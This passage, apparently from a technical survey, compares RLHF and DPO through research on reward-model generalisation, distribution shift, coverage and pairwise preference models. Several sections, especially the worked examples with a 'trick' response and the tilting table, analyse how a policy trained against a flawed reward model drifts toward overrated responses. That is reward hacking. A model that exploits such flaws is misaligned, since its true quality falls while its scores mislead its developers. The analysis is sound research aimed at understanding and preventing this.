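In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) ask why RLHF usually produces better policies than DPO. RLHF's reward model learns from the same comparisons that DPO uses. By the data-processing inequality, processing those comparisons can lose information about human preferences but can't add any. The responses that the policy writes during reinforcement learning don't add human judgements either, because the reward model scores them.

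Under idealised conditions, the two methods reach the same policy. Swamy and colleagues prove this for the case where training finds the exact optimum and the explicit reward models can represent the same reward functions as the policies' implicit rewards. With a reference policy, the proof also assumes that the network can represent the best policies. Both methods then choose the reward function that makes the recorded preferences most probable, and reinforcement learning only converts this function back into a policy.

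The experiments come close to these conditions but give a different result. The team trained open Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts. They started the reward model and the policy from the same supervised policy, fitted both to the same comparisons, and used DPO's loss for all policy training. In the offline version, the policy trained directly on the original comparisons. In the online version, it wrote 25 summaries of each post and trained on the two that the explicit reward model scored highest and lowest. With GPT-4o as the judge, the online version's win rate was 10–12 percentage points higher, and this gap stayed roughly constant with smaller fractions of the data.

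Online training also improved a policy that had already gone through offline DPO, with no new human judgements. Swamy and colleagues checked several explanations:

- More training steps do not account for the gap, since the two versions starting from the supervised policy took equally many.
- More data does not seem to either. Adding prompts until the online training set was nearly three times as large barely raised the win rate.
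- Reward models might make better use of comparisons from many different policies. But online training still improved the DPO policy when all the original comparisons came from the supervised policy.
- Offline DPO might fail to keep the policy close to the reference. Yet the gap appeared when both versions used the same penalty, and adding a stronger one to DPO in earlier work had not fully closed it.

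The team does not claim to have ruled these factors out entirely.

### A simple judge narrows the search

Swamy and colleagues propose that the reward function is often simpler than the best policy for it. Neural networks tend to need fewer examples to learn simple functions, even when they are large enough to represent complicated ones. Reward model training therefore finds a fairly simple rule that explains the comparisons, and reinforcement learning searches only among policies that are optimal under such a rule. DPO has to search among all policies, including those that would be optimal only for a very complicated reward.

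They illustrate this with a maze. A reward model can learn what counts as success from a few successful routes, each preferred to any route that hits a wall or misses the exit. But a policy needs to learn which way to turn at every position.

A language model faces something similar at each token. Leaving out the reference policy and setting $\beta=1$, the value it should assign to adding token $a$ to a partial response $s$ is

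$$Q(s,a) = \log \sum_{y \text{ starting with } s,\,a} e^{r(x,y)}$$

where the sum runs over every complete response that begins with $s$ followed by $a$. The token's probability is proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)}$. An explicit reward model needs to learn only $r$, a property of finished responses. DPO has to learn $Q$, which depends on everything the policy could still write.

This also explains why the result doesn't violate the data-processing inequality. The inequality limits how much information the comparisons contain, but two methods can differ in how well they use it. With unlimited comparisons, Swamy and colleagues expect the gap to disappear.

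Some evidence that judging summaries is simple comes from an experiment in which reward models of different sizes each picked the best of N summaries from a policy. A reward model much smaller than the policy picked about as well as one of the same size, and a much larger one did not do noticeably better.

They then tried to remove the generation–verification gap, because doing so should also remove the advantage of online training. In one experiment, the policy wrote two-word summaries, so writing them required almost no planning. GPT-4o wrote and ranked the training pairs because no human comparisons of such summaries existed. Online training raised the win rate by about one percentage point at most.

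The other experiment replaced human preferences with ROUGE-L, a metric that roughly counts how many words of a summary appear, in order, in a human-written reference summary. Judging a summary by this metric requires the reference summary, and anyone who has it can get the top score by copying it. Online training did not improve the DPO policy. But a second pass of offline DPO raised the score slightly, so the policy had not reached its limit.

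Both results fit the theory, but each experiment changed more than the generation–verification gap. Twenty-five two-word summaries may differ too little for selection to help much. Under ROUGE-L, the reward model had to predict a score that depends on a text it was not given. It may have been inaccurate, in which case it would fail to improve the policy under any of the competing explanations. All these experiments also concern summarisation. Swamy and colleagues say only that they found less evidence against their explanation than against the others.

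### How many fewer examples?

Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, construct a task in which an explicit reward model provably needs fewer comparisons. The policy writes two tokens, and the true reward for the first depends on only $k$ of its $d$ features. Given $n$ comparisons, the explicit model's error can shrink in proportion to

$$\frac{k\log d}{n}$$

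while DPO's error shrinks no faster than $d/n$ once $n$ is large. The policy's probability for the first token has to reflect the value of what may come second. This mixes the reward with the reference policy's own probabilities, so what DPO has to learn can depend on all $d$ features, even if the reward depends on only a few.

The saving depends on how few features matter. Shi and colleagues cite a finding that an effective reward model can rely on 4.2–7.5% of its features. A language model with 7 or 8 billion parameters often has 4,096 features in its last hidden state. With those numbers, $k\log d$ is between 35% and 62% of $d$, so the explicit model would need roughly 1.6 to 2.9 times fewer comparisons, if the unknown constants in the two formulas are similar. That would be worth a lot because human labels are expensive, but it is far smaller than the difference in difficulty between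 checking a Hamiltonian cycle and finding one.

The proof also relies on an estimator that restricts the reward model to a few features. A version that needs less compute has a weaker guarantee, with an error that falls only with the square root of $n$. Developers use neither when they train a reward model by ordinary gradient descent. In experiments with GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) and between 1,000 and 9,000 comparisons, Shi and colleagues did find that explicit reward models beat DPO's implicit rewards as the number of comparisons fell.

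An explicit reward model can also make things worse. If it cannot represent the true reward, the policy trains towards the wrong target. For unlimited data, Shi and colleagues derive which method produces the better policy:

| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy can represent the best policy** | Equally good | DPO at least as good |
| **Policy cannot** | RLHF at least as good | Either can be better |

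Experiments that froze parts of a network reproduced the two unequal cases. RLHF performed better with a restricted policy and a perfect reward model, while DPO performed better when the reward model was restricted instead. The advantage of learning to judge first therefore depends on the reward model being good enough for the task.

### How well do scorers generalise?

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, compared explicit and implicit reward models on responses unlike those in their training data. They trained three language models of 2 to 7 billion parameters on each of three preference datasets, then tested them on held-out pairs from the same dataset and on pairs from five others.

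On the held-out pairs, the explicit model was more accurate than the implicit one in 52% of experiments, about what chance would give. On the other datasets, it was more accurate over 90% of the time, and the implicit model's accuracy was 3% lower on average and 7% lower at worst. In one of the exceptions, a 2-billion-parameter model trained on conversations from Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two chatbots, was about one point more accurate on two of the other datasets when it used its implicit reward.

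One test by Lin and colleagues resembles what happens during RLHF. They kept the prompts the same but took new responses from two versions of Llama 3, one before and one after training on preferences. Explicit reward models were more accurate on both sets of responses.

The difference also affected the trained policies. After offline DPO, the policy beat GPT-4 on 10.1% of prompts in AlpacaEval, an automated test of instruction following. It was then trained for two rounds. In each round, the policy wrote responses, a reward model picked the best and worst, and DPO trained the policy on those pairs. The win rate rose to 13.9% with an explicit reward model and to 11.1% with the implicit reward.

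### Is writing to blame?

One possible explanation for these results is the generation–verification gap. An implicit reward model is also a policy, so it may judge badly because it has to learn to write at the same time. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, tested this with Hamiltonian cycles. They trained both kinds of reward model on pairs of routes, only one of which was a valid cycle.

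On new pairs, the explicit model was right 98.0% of the time and the implicit model 99.3%. But when asked to write cycles, the implicit model did not produce a single correct one.

This is possible because the implicit reward measures how much a response's probability has changed, whatever the probability was to begin with. Suppose the reference policy writes a correct cycle once in a billion attempts. A policy that does so once in 50 million attempts has raised the probability twentyfold. That increase can be enough to score correct cycles above incorrect ones, but the policy would still almost never write a correct one.

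Razin and colleagues attribute the difference in generalisation to the tokens that make up a response. For an explicit model whose hidden states stay fixed, one update on a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$ changes the score of a new response $y'$ by

$$\Delta r(x',y') = \eta\,(1-\sigma(\Delta))\;h(x',y')\cdot\big[h(x,y_c)-h(x,y_r)\big]$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $h$ is the last hidden state, and $\Delta$ is the gap between the two training responses' scores. The dot product is positive if the new response's hidden state is more like that of the chosen response. Hidden states tend to capture meaning, so the score of a paraphrase usually moves the same way as the original.

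The update to an implicit reward also depends on which tokens the responses share. Tokens that could appear in the same place compete for probability, so raising the probability of a chosen response can lower that of a paraphrase. Razin and colleagues trained both kinds of model on four responses that agreed with a statement and four that disagreed, and both learned to prefer the agreeing ones without error. On reworded responses, the explicit model was still right every time, but the implicit model was right only about 2% of the time.

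They then trained six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on larger datasets and averaged the accuracies:

| Trained on | Tested on | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | New pairs from the same dataset | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | The same pairs, reworded or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Maths and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Maths | New pairs from the same dataset | 97.1% | 97.2% |
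| Maths | Maths pairs from another dataset | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Maths | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

Explicit models did better than implicit ones on new wording, but not on new subjects. After training on chat, the implicit models were ten points better at judging maths and code. After training on maths, neither kind did much better than guessing on chat and code. An explicit model's advantage over a policy trained on the same pairs therefore depends on how the new responses differ from those in the training data.

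These results also weaken the support for the theory of Swamy and colleagues, who found that explicit reward models were more accurate on held-out summaries and took this as a sign that judging is easier to learn than writing. Reliance on particular tokens could produce the same difference. Razin and colleagues accept that the generation–verification gap may still explain why RLHF trains better policies than DPO, but they object to using it to explain why explicit reward models rank responses more accurately.

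### When judging is no easier

Language models don't always judge as well as they write. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) proposes that, unlike people, generative models can produce impressive work without a matching ability to understand it. Its experiments with text and images generally supported this, though results varied by task. Reward models are usually built from language models, so they may inherit this weakness.

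*Mind the Gap* (2024) measured how much language models gain from judging their own answers. Each model answered grade-school maths problems, judged its answers and filtered them by its own verdicts. The gap is the change in accuracy that this produced. These are results for the Qwen-1.5 family under three ways of judging, in percentage points:

| Parameters | Accuracy before filtering | Multiple-choice verdict | Yes-or-no verdict after written reasoning | Tournament between answers |
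|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 11.3% | −1.4 | 0.0 | +0.4 |
| 1.8 billion | 32.8% | +2.7 | +1.6 | −0.4 |
| 4 billion | 50.2% | +4.6 | +2.4 | +2.1 |
| 7 billion | 53.2% | +7.4 | +4.1 | +3.6 |
| 14 billion | 63.9% | −5.6 | +1.8 | +3.2 |
| 32 billion | 70.3% | −2.0 | +3.1 | −1.0 |
| 72 billion | 74.6% | +4.8 | +3.6 | +6.4 |

The smallest model gained almost nothing. For the larger ones, written reasoning always helped a little, but the other two methods sometimes made accuracy worse. The gap did not grow steadily with model size. Qwen-1.5 dates from early 2024, and prompting a model to judge differs from training it on comparisons, so current reward models may do considerably better. But even on maths, where checking should be easier than solving, the advantage depended heavily on how the model judged.

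The advantage of judging over writing is less clear for factual questions. A reward model can check whether a summary invents a detail by looking at the post. But to check a date that isn't in the prompt, it needs to have learned the date, just as the policy does to write it. An earlier evaluation with Qwen-2 found no gap between judging and writing on the Natural Questions dataset. *The Future of Facts* (2026) tested this again by training models on invented facts and controlling how often each one appeared. It found a robust gap, but only within a certain range of exposure to the facts. Whether judging is easier can therefore depend on the training data as well as the task.

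### Average accuracy and the highest scores

Most of this evidence is accuracy on pairs of responses, which counts every pair equally. Training pushes the policy toward the responses with the highest scores, and a reward model can be accurate on average but wrong about those.

Suppose a reward model ranks all responses correctly except for the 1% that contain some trick, such as a confident claim that nobody can check. These are the worst responses, but the model scores them highest. It makes a mistake only when exactly one response in a pair contains the trick, which happens in about 2% of random pairs. Its accuracy is therefore about 98%, far higher than the 63–73% that Meta and OpenAI reported for their reward models. But if the model is used to choose the best of 100 responses, it will choose one with the trick whenever there is one, and the chance of that is $1-0.99^{100}$, or 63%. With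 500 responses, the chance is over 99%.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that even a perfectly accurate reward model, one that ranks every response correctly, can improve the policy arbitrarily slowly. If it gives nearly the same score to everything the policy currently writes, the gradient is too small to change the policy much. A less accurate model that separates the scores more widely can then train the policy faster. Best-of-N sampling depends only on the ranking, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for it. Razin and colleagues found wider gaps between scores for explicit reward models than for implicit ones, even after correcting for scale. This gives developers a reason, apart from accuracy, to prefer explicit models for reinforcement learning.

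The 98% accuracy in the example with the trick also depends on which policy wrote the test responses. Reinforcement learning makes the trick more common because responses that use it get the highest scores. If half of the policy's responses contain the trick, half of all random pairs will have one response with it and one without, and the reward model will get all of those pairs wrong. Its accuracy on the policy's responses will then be 50% or less, even though its weights haven't changed.

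## Does the reward model face the same distribution shift as the policy?

In the example with the trick, the reward model became inaccurate only because the policy had started to write different responses. A policy can also suffer from distribution shift, because it first learns from text that people wrote and then has to continue its own. In both cases, a network receives inputs that were rare or missing in its training data, but the effects differ. A policy's mistakes can lead to further mistakes later in the same response, so its errors may grow with length. A reward model scores each finished response once, so one error does not cause the next. However, reinforcement learning moves the policy towards whatever the reward model scores highly, including the responses it overrates.

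### How a writer's mistakes compound

A supervised policy learns to predict the next token of a response someone else wrote, so the preceding tokens are always correct during training. When it generates a response, it has to continue from its own tokens. After a mistake, the text so far may be unlike any of its training examples, which makes another mistake more likely.

Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell analysed this problem in 2010 for imitation learning, in which a policy copies an expert's decisions. Suppose the policy departs from the expert's choice with probability $\epsilon$ at each step, measured in the situations that the expert gets into. Over $T$ steps, the chance of at least one mistake is no more than $T\epsilon$. After the first mistake the policy may get every remaining step wrong, which costs at most $T$. The expected extra cost is therefore at most

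$$T \times T\epsilon = T^2\epsilon$$

Errors can really grow this fast. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite a sequence-prediction example by Kääriäinen in which the expected number of mistakes is

$$\frac{T}{2} - \frac{1-(1-2\epsilon)^{T+1}}{4\epsilon} + \frac{1}{2}$$

This count can arise in a sequence of yes-or-no outputs where each should repeat the last. A wrong output then makes the next one wrong too, until a second copying error reverses the first. If $\epsilon$ is 1%, a policy that always sees the correct previous output averages 0.10 wrong outputs over 10 steps and 0.48 over 48, while one that continues from its own outputs averages 0.52 and 8.8.

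Ross and his co-authors proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The policy acts, an expert says what it should have done in each situation it reached, and the policy retrains on all the answers collected so far. Iterated RLHF applies much the same idea to the reward model, with labelers in the expert's place. DAgger reduces the extra loss to about $uT\epsilon$, where $u$ is the most loss that a single mistake can cause if the expert takes over afterwards. If mistakes are irreversible, $u$ can be as large as $T$ and the benefit disappears. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that in the worst case no algorithm avoids the $T^2$ growth, even when it can query the expert.

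That worst case may not describe language models well. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, trace part of the $T^2$ to the way earlier analyses measured error, as the share of individual steps that the policy gets wrong. Language models usually minimise log loss instead, the negative logarithm of the probability they give to the expert's choice. Added up over the steps, this is the log loss of the whole response, so a low value keeps the policy's distribution over whole responses close to the expert's. If the learner can represent the expert exactly, the expert is deterministic, and the total payoff lies between 0 and $R$, the policy falls short of the expert by at most about

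$$\frac{R\log|\Pi|}{n}$$

where $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the learner chooses among and $n$ is the number of demonstrations. This bound doesn't contain the length, and a response that earns a single overall score fits it well. If every step can earn a payoff of its own, then $R$ grows with length and so does the bound, though only linearly. But if the expert also chooses at random among several actions, as a person who could phrase a sentence in many ways in effect does, quadratic growth can return.

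Foster and colleagues trained imitators on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, and the imitators did no worse relative to the expert on longer tasks. Length also made little difference in simplified experiments with text, although those results were less clear. The researchers still think the instability people report in practice is probably real, and that existing theory is too coarse to explain it.

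In RLHF, reinforcement learning largely removes this shift for the policy, because the policy trains on its own responses, including its mistakes. DPO on a fixed set of comparisons does not remove it, because other policies may have written those responses.

### How a scorer's errors differ

A reward model never reads its own output, so if it misjudges one response, it can still judge the next one correctly. So its errors on a new policy's responses depend only on how often that policy writes the responses it misjudges. If the new policy $\pi$ never makes a response more than $C$ times as probable as the reference policy did, then

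$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[(\hat r - r^*)^2\big] \;\le\; C\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[(\hat r - r^*)^2\big]$$

where $\hat r$ is the learned reward and $r^*$ the true one. The length $T$ does not appear, but $C$ can be enormous. For the OpenAI summarisation policy that moved 19 nats, it would be about 180 million or more, which makes the guarantee worthless.

Still, this is only an upper limit, and a policy that changed for reasons unrelated to the reward model might not come near it. Suppose a developer switched the policy to a more formal style. The reward model would probably overrate some formal responses and underrate others, and many of the errors would cancel in the average. But reinforcement learning makes responses more common because they score highly, and some score highly because they are good while others do because the reward model overrates them. The reward model's errors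 on the new responses therefore tend to be overestimates.

### Exponential tilting

The optimum of the KL-penalised objective, familiar from the derivation of DPO, makes this precise. It multiplies each response's probability under the reference policy by $e^{\hat r(x,y)/\beta}$, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Mathematicians call this exponential tilting. Writing the learned reward as the true reward plus an error $e(x,y)$ splits the factor in two:

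$$e^{\hat r(x,y)/\beta} = e^{r^*(x,y)/\beta}\times e^{e(x,y)/\beta}$$

Training optimizes the policy for the sum of the true reward and the reward model's error. If the reward model overrates a response by 1, that error multiplies the odds of the policy writing it rather than a correctly scored response by $e^{1/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is the KL penalty coefficient. This factor is 2.7 at $\beta=1$, 55 at $\beta=0.25$ and 22,000 at $\beta=0.1$.

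Errors don't always make the policy worse. Suppose that among the reference policy's responses to a prompt, the true reward is normally distributed with variance 1, and the error is independent and normally distributed with variance $s^2$. At the optimum, the mean learned reward is $(1+s^2)/\beta$ higher than under the reference policy, and the mean true reward is $1/\beta$ higher. If the errors vary as much as the quality ($s^2=1$), half of the apparent gain is false. The true reward still rises as $\beta$ falls. Selecting on a noisy score makes the reward model's scores too optimistic, but it does not explain why quality would eventually fall. For quality to fall, some low-quality responses must have very high scores, though such responses can be rare.

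### An example with three kinds of response

Suppose the reference policy writes three kinds of response to a prompt:

| Kind | Share of responses | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90% | 0 | 0 |
| Good | 9.9% | 1 | 1 |
| Overrated | 0.1% | −1 | 3 |

The reward model scores 99.9% of responses exactly right. It misranks only pairs with exactly one overrated response, which make up $2\times0.001\times0.999$, or about 0.2%, of random pairs. Many random pairs are ties because both responses are of the same kind. The reward model misranks 1.1% of the other pairs.

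At $\beta=0.5$, the optimum works out as follows:

1. Ordinary responses keep their weight of 0.9, because $e^0=1$.
2. Good responses get a weight of $0.099\times e^{2}=0.732$.
3. Overrated responses get a weight of $0.001\times e^{6}=0.403$.
4. The weights add up to 2.035. Dividing by this gives shares of 44.2%, 35.9% and 19.8%.
5. The mean true reward is $0.359-0.198=0.161$, and the mean learned reward is $0.359+3\times0.198=0.954$.

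The same calculation for other values of $\beta$ gives:

| $\beta$ | Ordinary | Good | Overrated | Mean learned reward | Mean true reward | KL divergence (nats) | Misranked pairs, ties excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 90.0% | 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.102 | 0.098 | 0 | 1.1% |
| 1 | 75.7% | 22.6% | 1.7% | 0.277 | 0.209 | 0.10 | 8.8% |
| 0.67 | 62.8% | 30.9% | 6.3% | 0.498 | 0.247 | 0.39 | 23% |
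| 0.5 | 44.2% | 35.9% | 19.8% | 0.954 | 0.161 | 1.20 | 50% |
| 0.25 | 0.5% | 3.2% | 96.3% | 2.920 | −0.931 | 6.55 | 99.5% |

As $\beta$ falls, the learned reward keeps rising, while the true reward peaks near $\beta=0.67$ and then drops far below its starting point. At first the policy gains more from good responses than it loses from overrated ones, because good responses started out a hundred times as common. But the weight of overrated responses grows as $e^{3/\beta}$ and that of good ones only as $e^{1/\beta}$, so overrated responses eventually dominate, however rare they were at the start.

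With a perfect reward model, the mean true reward at $\beta=0.25$ would be 0.857. It would also be 0.857 if the reward model made the opposite mistake and gave a learned reward of −1 to rare responses with a true reward of 3. The policy would then miss the best responses but still improve a great deal, whereas overrating responses can make it worse than it was before training.

Accuracy on random pairs can also mislead a developer who measures it late in training. At $\beta=0.25$, 93% of random pairs from the policy contain two overrated responses. The reward model misranks only 7% of all pairs, compared with 32% at $\beta=0.5$, even though the policy is much worse at $\beta=0.25$.

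The KL penalty grows with how far the policy moves, whether or not the reward model is reliable there. The policy has to move $\log 1000$, or 6.9, nats to write only overrated responses. At $\beta=0.5$ the penalty for this move is 3.5 points of reward, more than the 3 points the reward model gives these responses. At $\beta=0.25$ the penalty is only 1.7 points, so the move increases the reward net of the penalty.

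A policy that moves 19 nats can specialise in much rarer kinds of response. Specialising in a kind that the reference policy writes once in a million times takes only 13.8 nats. OpenAI's largest summarisation dataset had about 65,000 comparisons. If all had been random pairs from one policy, about 130 would have included a one-in-a-thousand kind of response. For a one-in-a-million kind, the expected number is 0.13, so probably no labeler would have seen one.

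These figures describe the exact optimum, which real training may never reach, because reinforcement learning can only reinforce responses that the policy samples. In 100,000 samples, a one-in-a-thousand kind of response will appear about 100 times even before training makes it more common, but a one-in-a-billion kind might never appear unless earlier updates have moved the policy closer to it.

Low error on the training distribution therefore does not guarantee a good policy. In the example, the reward model's mean squared error is 0.016 on the reference policy's responses and 15.4 on those of the policy at $\beta=0.25$. Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues (2026), in *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization*, make the same point about a two-layer network that learns a reward depending on a single direction in its input. They evaluate the true reward of the resulting policy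 instead of the network's prediction error. Lowering $\beta$ helps by concentrating the policy on better responses, but it also amplifies the effect of whatever the network has failed to learn, so only a certain range of $\beta$ gives a good policy. That range shrinks if training weights its examples using an imperfect reward model. Their inputs follow a normal distribution, unlike text, so the exact range would not carry over to language models. Lukas Fluri and co-authors (2025) state the general conclusion in their paper's subtitle, that low training error does not guarantee low regret, where regret is the shortfall in true reward compared with the best policy.

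### When the shift does no harm

Distribution shift need not cause errors. Suppose that the Bradley–Terry model describes people's preferences correctly, and that some setting of the reward model's weights reproduces the true reward. Suppose also that every response has a positive probability of appearing in the comparisons, and that there are unlimited comparisons. Training then matches every predicted probability to people's actual preferences, which determines all the differences between scores, regardless of which policy produced the responses or how often. The reward model would be just as accurate on an optimised policy's responses as on the supervised policy's.

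Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, examine what happens when no setting of the weights reproduces the true reward, which they take to be the usual case. Statisticians call such a model misspecified. It has to accept errors somewhere, and training puts them where they add least to the loss, which is on rare responses. Let $\theta^\circ$ be the weights that minimise the expected loss on pairs from the supervised policy, and $\theta^*$ the weights that minimise it on pairs from a later policy $\pi^i$. Then by definition

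$$\mathcal{L}^{\pi^i}(\theta^\circ) \;\ge\; \mathcal{L}^{\pi^i}(\theta^*)$$

where $\mathcal{L}^{\pi^i}$ is the expected loss on the later policy's pairs. Unlimited comparisons from the supervised policy lead training to $\theta^\circ$, so they do not close this gap.

A reward model that scores summaries only by length shows how this happens. Suppose the true reward of a summary with $\ell$ tokens is $-\big(\frac{\ell-50}{10}\big)^2$, so that 50 tokens is ideal, but the reward model is linear, $\hat r = w\ell$. Of every 10,000 pairs from the supervised policy, 9,999 compare a 30-token summary with a 40-token one, and one compares a 60-token summary with a 70-token one.

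In the common pairs, the true rewards are −4 and −1, so 95% of people prefer the longer summary. In the rare pair, the rewards are −1 and −4, and 95% prefer the shorter one. The length difference is 10 tokens in both cases, so the line predicts the same probability that people prefer the longer summary. It fits best when that probability matches the overall share, which is still about 95%, so $w$ is about 0.3. More data only makes this estimate more precise.

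A policy trained on this reward will lengthen its summaries past 50 tokens. On pairs of 60 and 70 tokens, the reward model's average loss is about 2.9, whereas a line fitted to those pairs would have $w=-0.3$ and a loss of 0.19. But that line would be wrong about short summaries, so the best line depends on what the policy currently writes. A reward model that could fit a parabola would not have this problem, given enough comparisons.

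Ackermann and colleagues ran a similar demonstration using a true reward with many peaks and a reward model with only four hidden units. The reward model was accurate near the initial policy, but its accuracy dropped quickly as the policy moved away, and the true reward first improved and then got worse. To address this, they give more weight to old comparisons whose responses resemble the current policy's, though they say even this might not lead to the best policy.

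A network with billions of parameters can fit far more complicated functions than a line or a network with four hidden units, so this kind of misspecification may be milder in practice. However, even a large network cannot represent circular preferences if it gives each response a single score. When data are limited, a flexible model can also fit the common pairs equally well with many different functions that disagree about the rare ones.

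### Coverage when the data are limited

Even a reward model that could represent the true reward exactly may train a bad policy if some kinds of response appear in too few comparisons. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove this for a reward that is a weighted sum of $d$ known features, $r_\theta(x,y)=\theta\cdot\phi(x,y)$. In a language model, $\phi$ would be the last hidden state, and training would adjust only the scalar head. With high probability, after $n$ comparisons the maximum-likelihood weights satisfy

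$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n\Big[(\hat\theta-\theta^*)\cdot\big(\phi(x_i,y_i^1)-\phi(x_i,y_i^0)\big)\Big]^2}\;\le\;C\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $\theta^*$ now stands for the true weights, $y_i^1$ and $y_i^0$ are the two responses in comparison $i$, $C$ is a constant, and $\delta$ is the chance that the bound fails. The left-hand side is the typical error in the predicted gap between two compared responses. It shrinks as comparisons accumulate, but it says nothing about a gap that hardly any comparison tests. A feature that never differs between the two responses of a pair could have any weight at all without changing the left-hand side.

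Zhu and his co-authors construct cases where a policy that always picks the highest-scoring response has an expected true reward at least 0.1 below the best possible, for every number of comparisons $n$ greater than 1. In a simpler case, response A has a true reward of 1, and responses B and C have 0. People compare C with A once, and all the other comparisons are between A and B. C beats A with a probability of $\sigma(-1)$, or 27%. If it does, maximum likelihood puts C's score above A's by as much as the model allows, and the policy always picks C. The expected shortfall is therefore at least 0.27 however many comparisons people make, because the extra ones are all between A and B.

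Zhu and colleagues recommend pessimism, which means lowering the estimated reward of responses about which the comparisons provide little information. In the simple case, with scores measured relative to B's, every reward function that fits the data well puts A about 1 above B. C's single win is also compatible with reward functions that put C below B. A pessimistic method scores each response with the least favourable reward function that still fits the data, so it chooses A. Under a coverage assumption, the pessimistic policy's shortfall shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, so four times as many comparisons roughly halve it.

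Pessimism also depends on coverage, because a pessimistic policy will avoid even the best responses if the comparisons include nothing like them. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) lists limited coverage and the mismatch between the data and the target policy as fundamental difficulties of learning from a fixed dataset.

Zhu and his co-authors suggest that the KL penalty in InstructGPT can supply some pessimism. It does so only roughly, because the penalty depends on how rarely the reference policy generates a response, whereas pessimism would depend on how uncertain the response's reward is. Two equally rare responses get the same KL penalty even if labelers have compared one of them a thousand times and the other never. A developer who deliberately collected comparisons of rare responses could safely let the policy generate more of the good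 ones, but the penalty would not adjust automatically.

### Would reading both responses help?

In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) argue that a pairwise model, which reads both responses together, depends much less on the policy that produced its training data than a model that scores each response separately. They use a pairwise model to train a policy that no rival policy can beat more than half the time. The method is named after the Nash equilibrium in game theory, a pair of strategies where neither player can do better by changing only their own.

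"Nash Learning from Human Feedback", by Munos et al., considers the case of unlimited data, where the best pairwise model outputs the true share of people who prefer one response to the other. That share does not depend on how often a policy writes either response. A reward model gives each response a single score, and these scores have to fit many comparisons at once. The paper proves that, at the optimum, each response's predicted average win rate against the data policy's responses equals its true average win rate. If the Bradley–Terry model can't describe the preferences exactly, no single set of scores can match these averages for every data policy, so the best scores change when the data policy changes.

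Circular preferences make this easy to see. Suppose 80% of people prefer A to B, 80% prefer B to C, and 80% prefer C to A. The first data policy writes A and B equally often and C very rarely, and the second writes A and C equally often and B very rarely. With unlimited comparisons, the best scores are:

| Data policy writes mostly | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
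| A and B | 0.69 | −0.69 | 0 | A, C, B |
| A and C | −0.69 | 0 | 0.69 | C, B, A |

In the first row, the gap between A and B is $\log 4 = 1.39$, which matches the 80% preference. C beats A 80% of the time and B 20% of the time, so it wins half its comparisons on average, and its score is halfway between theirs. With the second data policy, B is the rare response in the middle, and the order of A and B reverses. A pairwise model would learn the same three 80% preferences from either dataset.

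So the claim is correct in this setting, but the setting removes most of the difficulties that reward models have with an optimised policy. If the Bradley–Terry model described people's preferences and the network could represent the scores, a reward model with unlimited data and full coverage would not depend on the data policy either. The proof therefore shows an advantage for pairwise models only to the extent that human preferences depart from Bradley–Terry. That advantage doesn't extend to kinds of response that are missing from the comparisons. A pairwise model trained without overrated responses has to extrapolate to predict how people would compare one with an ordinary response, and its prediction can be just as wrong as a reward model's score.

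Munos and colleagues acknowledge that, with finite data or an approximate model, the pairwise model may still depend on the policy that generated its training data, because its accuracy varies with how much data there is for each kind of response. They generally expect this dependence to be significantly weaker than a reward model's. Their method also adds a penalty on KL divergence from a reference policy, such as the one that generated the training data, partly because the pairwise model may be more accurate on responses like that policy's.

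Their experiments don't settle this question. They trained summarisation policies with several versions of the method and used PaLM 2, a large language model, to compare the results. The most successful version beat an ordinary RLHF policy in about 60% of comparisons. But the two policies were trained against different learned models, and the authors say the experiment was not meant to show which approach is better. Comparing finished policies also can't show whether the pairwise model stayed accurate for longer. To find out, researchers could train a pairwise model and a reward model on the same comparisons from a supervised policy, then measure how much accuracy each loses on pairs from later policies. Meta's pairwise models were slightly more accurate in *CharacterFlywheel*, but that result doesn't show how accuracy changes as a policy moves away from the training data.

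Munos and his co-authors expect pairwise models to have a practical benefit in iterated RLHF. A developer could keep the pairwise model from one round to the next and add new comparisons, whereas they say a reward model must be completely relearned as the data distribution changes. Developers already combine old and new comparisons when they retrain reward models, as OpenAI did in its summarisation project. If preferences are circular, a reward model trained on the combined data would compromise between the two rows of scores above, which a pairwise model would avoid. But the pairwise model would still need comparisons of the new policy's responses, because older comparisons may contain nothing like them.

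## How much accuracy does a reward model lose as the policy moves away from its data?

To measure the loss of accuracy, researchers need judgements of the new policy's responses that don't come from the reward model. Some have paid people for these judgements, and others have used a second model. Many experiments track the true quality of the responses as the reward model's score rises, without counting misranked pairs. A fall in quality shows that the reward model overrates some responses, but not how many pairs it misranks.

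### Human judgements of optimised summaries

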